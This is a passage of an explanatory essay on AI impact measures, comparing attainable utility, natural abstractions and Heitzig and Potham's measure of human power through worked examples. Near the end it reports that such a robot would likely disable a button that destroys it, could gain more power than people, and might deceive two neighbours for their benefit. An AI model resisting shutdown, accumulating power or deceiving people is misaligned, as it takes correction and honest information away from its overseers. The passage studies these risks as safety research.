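Wentworth has suggested that attainable utility may already take account of people's concepts. In the AXRP conversation, Filan asked whether Turner's use of many different goals was only superficially similar to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth said the two were directly related, because most goals are mainly about distant things. An average over many goals should therefore depend mostly on the short summaries that still matter far away, which are the natural abstractions.

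Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), represents a state as a list of numbers, each of which is the best result an agent could get for a different goal. Such a list is a kind of coarse description, because states that differ in their details can have the same list if they are equally good for every goal on it.

If Wentworth is right, a designer could protect the variables people track without asking anyone which ones those are. The idea works well for the weather, because the positions of air molecules have no foreseeable effect on most goals. It also explains the high penalty for gathering resources, since storage space and money are useful for nearly everything.

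The forest is a harder case because a good place for mushrooms matters to a few nearby families and to almost nobody else. An average dominated by distant goals would count the loss of the timber but give the mushroom spot very little weight.

Averaging over many goals does not help with the valve. Many goals depend on whether the tap runs, so averaging picks out the right variable. But each goal's value is calculated for an agent that knows about the valve and loses at most 1% by having to reopen it, so the average over a thousand goals also falls by at most 1%. Averaging can reduce the measures' differences over which variables matter, but it doesn't account for what people know.

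The variables might not match people's own in any case. Filan described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the natural summary of the house could depend on which direction someone observes it from. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024), a later conversation with Wentworth, begins with the idea that natural abstractions depend on one's goals. If they do, an average over everyone's goals could miss what one household needs to know.

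### A person who plans with a coarse model

A combined measure would estimate how well a person can achieve many different goals while planning with their own simplified model. The kitchen robot did this for one person with a few possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a more general version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. For each goal, they calculate the value the person expects, given the person's own view of the situation. This expectation determines what the person does. They also calculate how likely the person really is to succeed.

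Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticize relative reachability and attainable utility for taking the agent's perspective, and Balogh makes the same point. Their own measure of a person's power is:

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

C_g is the discounted probability that the person achieves goal g, and the sum covers all the goals the person might have. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which favors reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes then has 1 bit of power, since the sum is 1² + 1² = 2. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes in total, they can achieve each outcome with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and they have 0 bits.

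Suppose a resident of the house might want either a shower or flowers in the vase. To shower, the resident pours a unit of water into one of the two empty tanks at random. A resident who knows the valve is closed can reopen it first, which takes one step.

| What the AI does | C for a shower | C for flowers | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes the valve and tells the resident | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
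| Closes the valve and says nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Breaks the vase | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drills holes in both tanks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This ranking is better than any single measure's. The closed valve counts, but much less if the AI tells the resident about it. The broken vase and the ruined tanks count too, although neither makes the household's rule about water fail.

How much each loss counts depends heavily on which goals are listed. Breaking the vase and ruining the tanks count equally only because the list contains one goal for each. If the list had four more goals that needed water, the resident would start with log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Breaking the vase would reduce this by 0.26 bits, and ruining the tanks would reduce it to zero.

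Heitzig and Potham's robot tries to increase people's power, but an impact measure could instead penalize any loss of power compared with the baseline. The vaccine would then carry little or no penalty if people became able to do more, even though the forecasts were wrong.

The combined measure could also penalize the loss of the forest. Heitzig and Potham add up power across people in a way that gives more weight to those who have little:

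P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

Here the sum covers all the people. Suppose a villager and a landowner have 2 bits each, and the plain gives the landowner 3 bits but leaves the villager with 1. With ξ at 1, P falls from 1 to 0.68, although the total is still 4 bits. If the villager fell from 1 bit to zero, no gain for a landowner who already had at least 1 bit could offset that loss.

Heitzig and Potham's work also supports the claim that people achieve things by planning. In their model, the robot has a reason to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The bus company's AI would have the same reason to publish a timetable and keep to it. However, the 2025 version gives the robot this reason by having it assume that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because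 it is realistic. To protect real passengers, a designer would have to replace it with what passengers actually expect.

In a test of the method on a small grid, a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and was rewarded only for the person's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the grid contained only one simulated person and was small enough for the robot to learn with a lookup table.

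The combined measure does not solve the case of the warehouses, because an AI could gather enormous resources without a penalty as long as people could still do everything they could do before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. They also expect that in most situations it would disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. A designer would still need a separate penalty on the AI's own gains, as in attainable utility preservation.

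The robot might also deceive people. Suppose two neighbors would each save water during a drought only if they believed that the other was already doing so. The robot could tell both of them this before it was true, and both might end up with more water. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about one another's behavior and what the robot predicts. This penalty resembles the predictability criterion, applied to people's models of other people. They also warn that the robot's own model of the world could become convenient but inaccurate, so that it overestimates how much people can do.

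### When people want a large impact

Wentworth's main objection applies to all these penalties. An AI limited to low impact probably can't do high-impact tasks, and people want some of those done. On AXRP, Filan suggested that people who wanted the energy-intensive exotic material could gradually raise the permitted impact until the AI had made enough. Wentworth replied that any new industries they built with the material would also have a large impact.

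An example with invented numbers shows when a penalty can separate wanted changes from harmful ones. Suppose making a vaccine earns the AI 100 points and has an impact of 5, while clearing the forest earns 60 points and has an impact of 4. Under the formula U = u − μR, the AI makes the vaccine if the weight μ is below 20 and leaves the forest alone if μ is above 15, so any weight between 15 and 20 works. But if the vaccine has an impact of 8, the AI makes it only if μ is below 12.5, and no weight allows the vaccine while protecting the forest.

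A penalty can therefore separate the two only if the wanted task earns more reward per unit of impact than the harmful one. Gradually relaxing the penalty doesn't change these ratios, but a better measure of impact can. The combined measure would help with the vaccine because it doesn't have to penalize gains. It would help less with new industries, which usually take something away from people who depended on the old ones. The designer would have to decide which of those losses are acceptable.

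Wentworth prefers to work on what he calls ambitious value learning, which aims to give an AI a full understanding of what people want. He would also be happy with an AI that helps people and lets them correct it, if researchers can work out how to build it. But he thinks less ambitious goals make it easier for researchers to believe they are solving the problem while ignoring its hardest parts.
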